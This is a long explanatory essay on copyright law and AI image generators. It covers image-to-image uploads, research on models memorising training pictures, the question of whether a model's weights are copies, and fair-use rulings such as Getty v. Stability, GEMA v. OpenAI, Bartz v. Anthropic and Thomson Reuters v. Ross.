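In the German and Japanese cases closest to this problem, people altered pictures without a generator. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a photographer's claim over an altered portrait of an actress. A Berlin newspaper's website had published it among the entries in a contest to make celebrities look fat with photo-editing software. The court held that a parody need not be a creative work in its own right or make fun of the photograph it uses, but a lower court still had to balance the photographer's interests against freedom of expression. Somebody who types one instruction into a generator could rely on the holding that a parody need not be a creative work in its own right.

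When parody is not at issue, German courts now ask whether the later product recognisably takes over creative elements of the earlier one. A similar overall impression is not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union set this test in December 2025, in the furniture cases *Mio* and *konektra*. German law generally lets people adapt a work in private but requires permission to publish or exploit the adaptation, so a dispute would tend to centre on the published picture.

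In a Chinese case, users of an image-generation platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, to train LoRAs that could draw him, and other users then generated new pictures of him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable in 2024 for contributing to infringement, and an appeal court upheld the decision that December. The Hangzhou judges were more lenient about the input and training stage than about the output and its use. The case concerned fine-tuning rather than a single reference picture, but in both situations the question is whether the character is recognisable in the resulting picture.

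Japanese courts find infringement only if the defendant relied on the earlier work and people can directly perceive its essential expressive features in the new one. In a 2018 Tokyo District Court case, an illustrator had used a stock photograph of a man with a coffee cup as the model for a small drawing in a fan comic. The illustrator had plainly relied on the photograph, but the claim failed because the simplified drawing no longer showed its light, shade and texture. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 applies the same two requirements to AI and gives image-to-image generation as an example where reliance is clear. According to the Agency, a Japanese exception for data analysis can cover the upload itself, but not if the user aims to get an output similar to the uploaded work.

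The illustrator would probably have won over the coffee-cup drawing in Germany as well, because little of the photographer's creative work was recognisable in it. In California, if Wu's reasoning holds, the illustrator might win on the drawing but still have to defend copying the photograph into the generator. Under Japan's guidance, the legality of the upload depends on the output the user intended, which avoids punishing harmless experiments but requires evidence of that intent.

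### Artists who upload their own drawings

An artist can also give a generator one of their own drawings, which raises the question of whether they own the result. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, under present technology, a prompt alone does not give the user enough control to be the author of the output. But if an artist's own work remains perceptible in the output, the report considers the artist the author of at least that part.

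The Office's example is *Rose Enigma*. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand, loaded the drawing into Stable Diffusion and prompted it for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The generator added realistic surfaces, depth and lighting. It kept the outline of the mask, the placement of the features and the arrangement of stems, buds and leaves. The Office registered the work in 2023, but only for the human drawing that remained clearly visible and could be separated from what the generator had added.

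Kashtanova had received less copyright protection for an earlier comic, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose pictures Midjourney generated from prompts. The Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images.

Strength therefore affects an artist's own rights as well. At a setting of 0.3, most of a drawing survives, and the artist keeps the copyright in what survives. At 0.8, the artist may be able to claim only a rough layout, which gives little protection against someone who copies the finished picture. The rule suits a comics artist who inks a page and uses a generator to colour it, since anyone who copied the page would almost have to copy the line work. It suits a concept artist less well, because a loose thumbnail may contain the whole idea of a painting but hardly any of its visible expression.

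Uploading somebody else's panel gives the user no such benefit. Section 103 of the Copyright Act does not protect any part of a new work that uses existing material unlawfully.

### One film still, four uses

Suppose a studio has filmed the comic. One still shows the heroine landing on the roof in her cracked porcelain half-mask, with a neon sign reflected in a puddle. Four people in the United States upload the still without permission.

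A student who wants to study the composition of a film still runs it through image-to-image at strength 0.8, which probably keeps only the layout, and saves the result on a laptop. The upload is a complete copy, and American law has no general exception for private copying. The studio is unlikely to find out, and the student would still have a good fair use argument because the purpose is study and the result doesn't substitute for the film.

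A cartoonist uses the still for a parody in which the heroine lands, slips in the puddle and has to fill in an accident report. The joke works only if readers recognise the mask and the framing, so the output may well be substantially similar to the still. Fair use can allow this when the new work comments on the old one, as the Supreme Court explained in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), and the same argument should cover uploading the still to the generator. The defence is weaker when the joke has another target. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a book that put *Star Trek* characters into closely copied Dr. Seuss scenes, because it did not make fun of Dr. Seuss. A cartoonist who used the heroine only to mock the city's building inspectors would be in a similar position.

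An insurance company asks for a licence to use the still in an advertisement, and the studio refuses. The company's agency then uses a structure guide to extract the pose and the skyline, and generates an unmasked man on a different roof. This output may be lawful, since anyone can photograph a person crouching on a roof. But the studio can sue over the upload, as Alcon did, and fair use is hard to argue when the agency used the still commercially to get around a licence that the studio sells to others. The agency would have been safer staging its own photograph. If it had kept the mask, the studio could also sue over the advertisement.

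A fan uses the still as the first frame of a five-second clip in which the heroine stands up and walks to the edge of the roof. The first frame is nearly an exact copy of the still, and the rest show the studio's character in a new scene, which makes the clip a derivative work. Changing the prompt won't help much, because the method is designed to preserve the starting picture. The fan earns nothing from the clip, which helps a little with fair use, but posting it gives the public a new scene with the heroine, which only the studio has the right to make or license.

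## Whether a trained model contains copies of its training pictures

If a generator produces a near-copy of a film still from a short prompt, the studio may argue that the model itself is a copy. If Stable Diffusion's weights contain protected pictures, everyone who downloads the weights copies those pictures, and a court could forbid the developer to distribute them. Otherwise, a copyright owner can complain only about the copies the developer made for training and about particular outputs.

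### Memorisation, style and character

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a particular training picture closely. Researchers need a cut-off for "closely", and the best-known one comes from Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They measured the distance between two pictures a and b as

distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. If every value is off by 15% of the scale, the distance is 0.15, and the researchers counted a training picture as extracted when an output came at least that close. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02 on average. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz and its generated twin were 0.031 apart.

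This is a strict test. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable one, but even the closest training pictures were more than 0.3 away from it. At least in this output, the model had learned a face from many photographs without memorising any of them. A shared style is an even looser resemblance, because an output can have an artist's line and palette without matching the composition of any training picture.

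Copyright can protect a character as well as individual pictures. Carlini's test does not count a new picture of the masked heroine on a beach as memorised, even if the picture infringes the copyright in her as a character. A lawyer could argue that the weights then hold protected expression in some form. Counting memorised pictures therefore understates how much comics publishers and film studios might complain about.

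### The first extraction experiments

Carlini and colleagues tried to extract training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. They chose the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training set, since earlier work suggested that models memorise repeated examples far more often. They then gave the model each picture's caption 500 times, which produced 175 million pictures. The model starts each picture from fresh random noise, so its outputs for the same caption normally differ. If at least ten of the 500 outputs were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model was reproducing a training picture and checked whether it was.

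They found 94 pictures within the 0.15 threshold. They also checked the 1,000 likeliest candidates by eye and found 13 near-copies that the formula had missed. The paper gives the total as 109, although these two figures add up to 107. The near-copies make up about one in 3,300 of the pictures most likely to be memorised, so the rate for an ordinary picture was presumably much lower. Recognisable people were the main subject of 58% of the extracted pictures, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters. About a third carried an explicit notice restricting copying.

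The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most repeated pictures from Imagen, a Google generator. Carlini and colleagues call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the rates aren't comparable because the Stable Diffusion test covered the 350,000 most repeated pictures. In a better comparison, they looked for unusual pictures that appeared only once in the training data, and extracted three out of 500 from Imagen but none out of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. A model can therefore memorise a picture that appears only once, although duplication makes this more likely.

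In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues used a broader definition. They counted an output as a replica if any foreground or background object in it appeared identically in a training picture, apart from minor changes such as flipping or cropping. They generated pictures from 9,000 random captions in the training data, one per caption, and used a copy-detection program to search for matches. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 for similarity, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying above that level. One example closely followed a poster for the film *Captain Marvel*.

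Somepalli's 1.88% and Carlini's one in 3,300 don't conflict, because they measure different things. Somepalli and colleagues counted partial copies and divided by the number of outputs, while Carlini and colleagues counted whole pictures and divided by the number of training pictures they had targeted. Somepalli's figure is also an underestimate, because the team could search only 12 million training pictures, less than 0.6% of the total. For instance, the model reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training set but outside the part they searched.

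None of the 9,000 outputs matched the picture whose caption had prompted it, and the copies were of other pictures. A phrase such as "Canvas Wall Art Print" could produce the same sofa about 20% of the time, with a different painting above it. An artist who tests a generator only with the captions of their own drawings could therefore miss copies that other people's prompts produce.

### Duplicates, templates and small training sets

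In Somepalli's experiment, the training pictures that were closely matched appeared 34.1 times on average, against 11.6 times for a random picture. Most of the pictures Carlini and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, though their method looked for such pictures in the first place. Repetition matters because the training program can adjust the weights towards the same picture each time it appears. The effect depends on how often a picture is repeated relative to the others. Somepalli and colleagues point out that if every picture appeared 1,000 times, the result would be the same as if each appeared once, given the same amount of training.

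A trained model is most likely to contain copies of famous pictures, because websites repost them. Studios put the same promotional stills on thousands of pages, which would help explain why Gary Marcus and Reid Southen obtained near-exact film frames from Midjourney in their 2024 investigation. A model is less likely to contain a copy of a panel from an obscure comic, unless fans have turned the panel into a meme.

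Removing duplicate pictures before training reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training picture intact but varies one part, such as the painting above a sofa. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found that systems with de-duplicated training sets still produced template verbatims. Comics covers and film posters often reuse a figure against different backgrounds, and a program that compares whole pictures can easily miss these partial duplicates.

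A small training set also makes copying more likely. Somepalli and colleagues trained models from scratch on photographs of faces. A model trained on 300 photographs mostly produced copies, and one trained on 3,000 produced some. With the full set of about 30,000, outputs resembled the training faces without duplicating them. The experiment doesn't directly apply to a hobbyist who trains a LoRA on twenty panels, because a LoRA starts from a finished model, but a set that small may still lead to copying.

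### Research on newer models

Much recent work studies how memorisation happens. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) traces it to the first denoising steps, where the model's prediction leans too strongly towards the training picture, leaving later steps little room to depart from it. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) looks instead at the lists of numbers that represent the user's prompt. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that typical pictures are the ones at risk. That seems to conflict with the three unusual pictures Carlini extracted from Imagen, and it isn't clear yet which pattern holds for large commercial generators.

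Image generators other than diffusion models can also contain copies of their training pictures. Antoni Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered 698 training pictures from one large model that predicts a picture piece by piece (*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, 2025). Chen Chen, Daochang Liu and Chang Xu (2024) tested video models separately for copied content and copied motion, and found memorisation widespread in the models they tested. A search that compares single frames would miss copied motion.

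Other researchers try to stop the copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) changes the model's attention calculation while it generates a picture, because people who build on a finished model usually can't retrain it. This may keep a memorised picture out of the output, but it doesn't change the weights. In *Finding Dori* (2025), Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested a stronger remedy, deleting the parts of the network that seemed responsible for a memorised picture, but small changes to the numerical form of the prompt brought the picture back. So a developer who blocks an infringing output hasn't shown that the picture is gone from the model.

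*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as captions and access to the training set. Researchers can get these for Stable Diffusion because LAION published its list of images and captions. They can't get them for Midjourney, Veo or FLUX 3, so outsiders can show that these products copy a famous still, but not how often they copy their training pictures in general.

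### A byte or so per picture

The main technical argument against calling a model a copy is that its file is too small to contain the training pictures. Thomas Brox, a computer scientist, made this argument as an expert witness for Stability AI in the English case brought by the photo agency Getty Images. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the LAION-5B dataset takes up around 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 fit into 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is therefore about 64,000 times larger than the model.

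Dividing the model by the number of pictures makes the point more vividly:

| Number of pictures | Where the number comes from | Model size per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 5.85 billion | All of LAION-5B | 0.6 bytes |
| 2 billion | Somepalli and colleagues' figure for initial training ("over 2B") | 1.7 bytes |
| 160 million | Carlini and colleagues' figure for the training set | 21.5 bytes |

The two research teams disagree about the size of the training set, but the conclusion is the same with either figure. One byte can distinguish 256 possibilities. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 bytes, and a decent JPEG of it takes perhaps 50,000. No method of compression could fit recognisable versions of all the pictures into the model file. A larger model, with 12 billion weights of two bytes each and a billion training pictures, still has only 24 bytes per picture.

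Brox concluded that it is "impossible to store all training images in the weights". This leaves room for storing some of them, because an average doesn't show how a model divides up its capacity. At 50,000 bytes each, the 107 pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted would need 5.35 million bytes, or 0.16% of the file. The rest could consist entirely of general patterns. The experts in the Getty case also agreed in their joint primer that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual pictures.

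The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz shows how little one can conclude from the average. The prompt was only her name, fifteen characters long, and the starting noise was random, so the information about the shape of her hair and the fall of the light must have been in the model. The file can contain the portrait even though no part of it looks like one and the model has to calculate it, because a JPEG also stores numbers from which software calculates the pixels. A better objection is that a model from which one can extract a few hundred pictures out of billions isn't a compressed archive of the collection.

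A LoRA can be large enough to hold copies of its training pictures. A 40-megabyte add-on trained on twenty panels has two megabytes for each panel, more than a good JPEG needs. That doesn't prove that the file contains the panels, but its owner can't argue that it is too small to contain them.

### Comparing a model with one that never saw the picture

Some computer scientists have looked for a mathematical guarantee against copying. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed the best-known one, near access-freeness, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They took the idea from copyright law, in which somebody who never had access to a work can't have copied it. For a protected work C, they imagine a "safe" model whose developer left C out of the training data. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every such work C, every prompt x and every output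 y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the real model answers the prompt x with the output y, and safe_C(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. Suppose k is 10 and a generator that never saw the rooftop panel would draw it by chance once in a trillion attempts. The real model may draw it at most 1,024 times as often, or about once in a billion attempts.

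Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. The developer divides the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If only one model was trained on the panel, the other will almost never produce it, so the combined model will almost never produce it either. The value of k depends on how much the two models' probabilities overlap. If they overlap by half, k is log₂(1/0.5) = 1.

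It is hard to keep each work in only one half. The rooftop panel may appear in the publisher's archive, on a T-shirt and in a review, and both models will then have learned it. Keeping a character in only one half is even harder. To build a safe model for the heroine, the developer would have to remove every picture of her, including fan art.

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) challenges the definition, proving that a near access-free model can still let users copy a training work verbatim. One weakness is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a model trained on a black-and-white drawing of 10,000 pixels answers the prompt "pixel 1" with the true colour of the first pixel, "pixel 2" with that of the second, and so on. A safe model would guess each colour correctly half the time, so this model is only twice as likely to give the true answer, and k is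 1. After 10,000 prompts the user has the whole drawing. No real generator works like this, but the example shows that meeting the limit doesn't rule out copying.

Cohen's alternative takes the user's behaviour into account. If the user would have been unlikely to copy a work in a "clean room", a setting without access to it, the model must keep the risk of copying low for that user. Cohen proved that differential privacy, a way of training that limits how far any one example can change a model, provides this protection if no work's protected content appears in more than one training example. Duplicates are therefore a problem here as well. In practice, differential privacy reduces quality, and Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing techniques did not offer an acceptable compromise.

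Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues had already objected in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) that copyright lets people take ideas and facts from a work, and sometimes expression, while a mathematical limit on a work's influence doesn't separate what may be taken from what may not. That objection seems right. Near access-freeness also covers only outputs, so a developer who achieved it would still have copied every picture for training.

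### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty sued Stability in London over millions of photographs, but by the end of the trial in June 2025 it had dropped most of its copyright claim. It dropped the claim over training because it accepted that there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and the claim over outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. Only the claim of secondary infringement remained. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes by importing or distributing an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

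Getty argued that making the weights in the United Kingdom would have been an infringement, because training them involves copying its photographs. It did not argue that the weights store the photographs, and it argued that its case did not require this.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. She agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, since people now keep copies in cloud storage, which Parliament could not have foreseen in 1988. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some time contained a copy of the work. Her main precedent, *Sony v. Ball* (2004), treated memory chips as infringing copies for the fraction of a second in which they held a copied video game. She held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were never an infringing copy, because they are the product of patterns learned from the pictures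 and have never stored any of the pictures themselves.

The judge's statement that the model stores none of the works rests on an agreed position. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's own works, and Getty didn't claim that it had, so she never had to decide what follows when an owner proves that a model can reproduce a particular picture. The experts did agree that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of training pictures. The judgment also records a Stability employee's email from February 2023 about models in development that the company could not release because of "replicating logos, copyrighted artworks".

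Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel question on which reasonable lawyers may differ (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, published the week of the hearing, reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, a downloadable model that has memorised nothing could still infringe British copyright because its developer copied pictures abroad without permission. Online services might not infringe, since Smith found that people who use Stability's own website, which runs on servers outside the country, don't import the model.

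### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court found that a model contained copies of works it was trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

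The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and ruled out coincidence. It concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, even though they took the form of probabilities spread across many numbers. A copy exists if people can perceive the work with technical help, and a prompt was enough to retrieve these lyrics. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court found infringement in both the model and the outputs, and ordered OpenAI to stop and disclose information. It also refused to apply the German exception for text and data mining. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges considered both points too clear to need a reference to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

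The two courts had different evidence. GEMA proved that the model could reproduce nine named works, while Getty proved this for none. An English judge with GEMA's evidence might have found a copy, and the Munich judges might have rejected a claim like Getty's. But the courts also understood storage differently, since the London judge did not count learned patterns as a copy, while the Munich judges did if the pattern was exact enough to reproduce the work.

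The German court's reasoning should also apply to pictures. If typing a comics character's name reliably produces one known cover, the publisher can make nearly the same argument as GEMA. The output will match the original less exactly than with song lyrics, and the publisher would have to show that it takes creative elements of the cover. The ruling does not help an illustrator whose style the model imitates.

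OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case was pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The appeal will probably focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. The Higher Regional Court may disagree with the lower court about whether the question needs to go to the EU's highest court.

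### The copyright claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI*

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a copy broadly, as a material object that fixes a work so that people can perceive it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". The illustrators in *Andersen* argue that Stable Diffusion fits this definition. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed their copyright claims to continue, including the theory that the model contains their works and that distributing it therefore distributes the works. He reasoned that if the model stores pictures as mathematical representations, they are still fixed, only in another medium, so the form of storage was no reason to dismiss the claim at that stage.

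The illustrators relied partly on extraction research and partly on a statement by Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI. He had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Stability's expert in London later used a similar size comparison to show that a model can't store its training pictures. Mostaque's claim can't be literally true, because the file is too small to hold that much information. But because it came from the company's chief executive, it made the allegation plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

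Orrick also let a claim of induced infringement proceed, on the theory that Stability had promoted a product that would lead its users to infringe. The claims over artists' names are separate.

The illustrators will need evidence about their own pictures to prove that the model is a copy. The experiments suggest this will be difficult for most artists and easier for those whose work people repost constantly. Sarah Andersen, the first named plaintiff, draws a popular webcomic, so her strips may well have many duplicates in the training data. The theory also fits badly with a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group with the same complaint. Memorisation varies from picture to picture, so the defendants can argue the court would have to examine each one. A claim about copying for training suits a group better, because all the pictures were copied in much the same way.

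An order of 28 September 2026 postponed the case again. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new timetable. The opening expert reports, where any new evidence of memorisation would probably appear, are due on 8 December 2026, and the exchange of expert evidence ends on 12 April 2027. Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists may sue as a class and whether to grant summary judgment, which means deciding claims without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. He has set no trial date, but wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. The copyright claims continue against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway.

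## Fair use and the purpose of training

Whether or not a finished model contains any of its training pictures, the developer copied all of them to train it. In the United States the main defence to that claim is fair use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) makes the argument at length in support of OpenAI, which the *New York Times* and others have sued over written works. Developers of image generators can use the same argument, which has four premises:

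1. Training extracts statistical patterns from works and doesn't show the works to anyone.
2. This purpose differs from that of the works themselves, which people made to entertain or inform.
3. A developer has to copy whole works to extract the patterns.
4. The public gains, because people use the resulting tools to make new things.

The premises mostly concern the first three fair-use factors. The fourth factor, harm to the market, depends on different evidence.

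### Purpose, kind of work and amount

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or adds a new character instead of replacing the original. The Ninth Circuit has applied this test to programs that copy pictures in bulk. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), an image search engine had copied Leslie Kelly's photographs without permission and displayed them as thumbnails. The court held that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly took the photographs for people to look at and enjoy, while Arriba used them as an index, and a thumbnail was too small to replace the original. The court reached the same result for Google's image search in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007).

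The search engine cases are useful precedents for AI developers because the search engines copied huge numbers of complete pictures without permission. But a search engine helps people find the photographer's picture, whereas an image generator gives them a different one.

The second factor is the kind of work, and it rarely decides a case. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, so this factor favours the owner of a comic panel or film still more than the owner of a plain product photograph.

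The third factor is the amount taken. Copying a whole work normally counts against the copier, but courts accept it when the copier's purpose requires it. Arriba had to copy entire photographs because users couldn't have recognised a fragment. The U.S. Department of Justice adds an argument from the Google Books case, *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), that this factor depends on how much of the work the public gets to see, and the public sees none of it through training alone.

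### What *Warhol v. Goldsmith* changed

Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use the portrait as a reference for one illustration, which it commissioned from Andy Warhol. Warhol also made 15 other works from the photograph without Goldsmith's knowledge. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of those works, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a special issue. Goldsmith received no money or credit for the cover.

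The trial judge had found Warhol's series transformative because it turned Prince from a vulnerable young man into an icon. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. A new meaning or message isn't enough on its own, because most derivative works have one. A film adds a great deal to the comic it adapts, but the right to make it still belongs to the comic's copyright owner. The court compared the works' purposes and found that Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince used to illustrate magazine stories about him. When two works share a purpose that closely and the later use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against fair use, unless the copier has another justification.

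A developer therefore can't rely only on a generator's pictures looking new. But the court ruled on only one use, the magazine licence, and expressed no view on whether Warhol was entitled to make the series. Developers rely on this part of the decision because, if courts must judge each use separately, they can find that training is fair even if some outputs infringe.

*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, responds differently to *Warhol*. It notes that universities learned how to improve AI by training on ever larger collections, and argues that companies that train on copyrighted works share this further purpose of creating and improving AI. This history supports fair use for research, but it gives less support to a company that sells illustrations by subscription, because under *Warhol* the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

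### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled on a suit by book authors against Anthropic over its language model Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It kept the files in a central library, including files of books it had decided not to use for training.

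Alsup considered the training and the library separately. According to JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library*, he found the training "quintessentially transformative" and therefore fair use, at least for books from lawful sources. Scanning the bought books was also fair use because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. The pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought those books and its later use of some of them for training did not excuse keeping them all.

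Lee (2025), a copyright scholar and photographer, told the US Senate the following month that Alsup had been right about the purpose of training. However, the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* therefore describes the ruling as one about models that do not substantially reproduce their training content. The companies suing Midjourney can show recognisable characters in its output, so a judge could distinguish *Bartz* on that ground.

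Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies, with damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. It agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had already found the training fair and Anthropic was paying for having pirated the books.

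The number of books fell from seven million to 480,000 partly because many files were duplicates and partly because the settlement covered only works whose owners had registered the copyright in time. An illustrator who never registers individual drawings would have no claim to a share of a similar settlement.

### Where film frames come from

Few training pictures fit either of Alsup's categories. A publisher that posts the rooftop panel on its website invites people to view it, and every visitor's browser makes a copy. LAION and the developers who used its list neither bought the panel nor took it from a pirate library, and *Bartz* doesn't settle whether copying it from the publisher's site counts as lawful access. The same collection may also include the panel from a fan site that posts scanned comics without permission, and a list of billions of links doesn't distinguish authorized copies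 from unauthorized ones.

Films are harder for developers to copy legally than printed comics. A company can buy a comic and scan it, much as Anthropic did with books, but if it buys a film on disc, it has to break the encryption to copy any frames. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits breaking the encryption, separately from copyright infringement, and in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit rejected the argument that fair use excuses it. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), VidAngel had bought discs, decrypted them and streamed the films to customers with objectionable scenes removed. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order stopping it, because buying a disc permits the buyer to watch the film but not to decrypt it. University researchers have a limited exemption for text and data mining of films, but commercial developers don't.

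Subscription streams are usually encrypted. YouTube videos play without a password, so it is less clear that someone who downloads them has broken an access control. Uploaders license their videos to Google under its terms of service, but a fan who uploads a scene from a film has no rights in it to license.

Judges also disagree about how much a pirated source matters. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria treated downloading pirated books as part of the training it served. The U.S. Copyright Office takes a middle position, that knowingly using pirated works counts against fair use but does not decide the case. A studio therefore has good reason to investigate how a developer got its frames. A claim under section 1201 could succeed even if the training was fair use.

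### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first appellate ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), came on 29 September 2026 from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's decision. Ross, a start-up founded by three students, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court decisions, which anyone may copy.

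To train its legal research product, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court decisions, each labeled on a scale from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions, and the trial court found that they had unmistakably copied 2,243 of them. Ross's advertisements compared its product with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched from Westlaw to Ross.

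The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely left fair use for a jury to decide in 2023. He changed his mind in February 2025 and, guided by *Warhol*, ruled for Thomson Reuters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling.

Ross's best argument was that its users never saw a headnote. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted that this "arguably" made Ross's purpose slightly different. But Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. The court called this "minimally transformative, at best". Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross had already conceded at the June hearing that "at some level" the two products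 were the same to a user.

Ross also cited *Sega* and later software cases, which allowed copying that was necessary to reach unprotected code. It lost on this point because it used headnotes only to save time and could have written its questions from the free court decisions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The second factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are largely factual. On the third factor, Ross argued that it had used a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court regarded each headnote as a complete work.

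Brinsa reports that Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court said this counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters to fair use. A developer that rips videos in breach of a website's terms could face the same criticism.

The court noted that Ross's system was not generative: it returned existing passages and wrote nothing. Bibas had said the same about his own ruling, and Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) objected that the distinction "remains murky". Lawyers now disagree about how broadly the appeals court's reasoning applies. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's analysis is a bad sign for companies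 sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. It also argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect an idea's wording when there are hardly any other ways to express the idea. Mills reports that the ruling bars fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court stated its holding more narrowly, basing it on Ross's highly similar purpose and its aim of competing directly.

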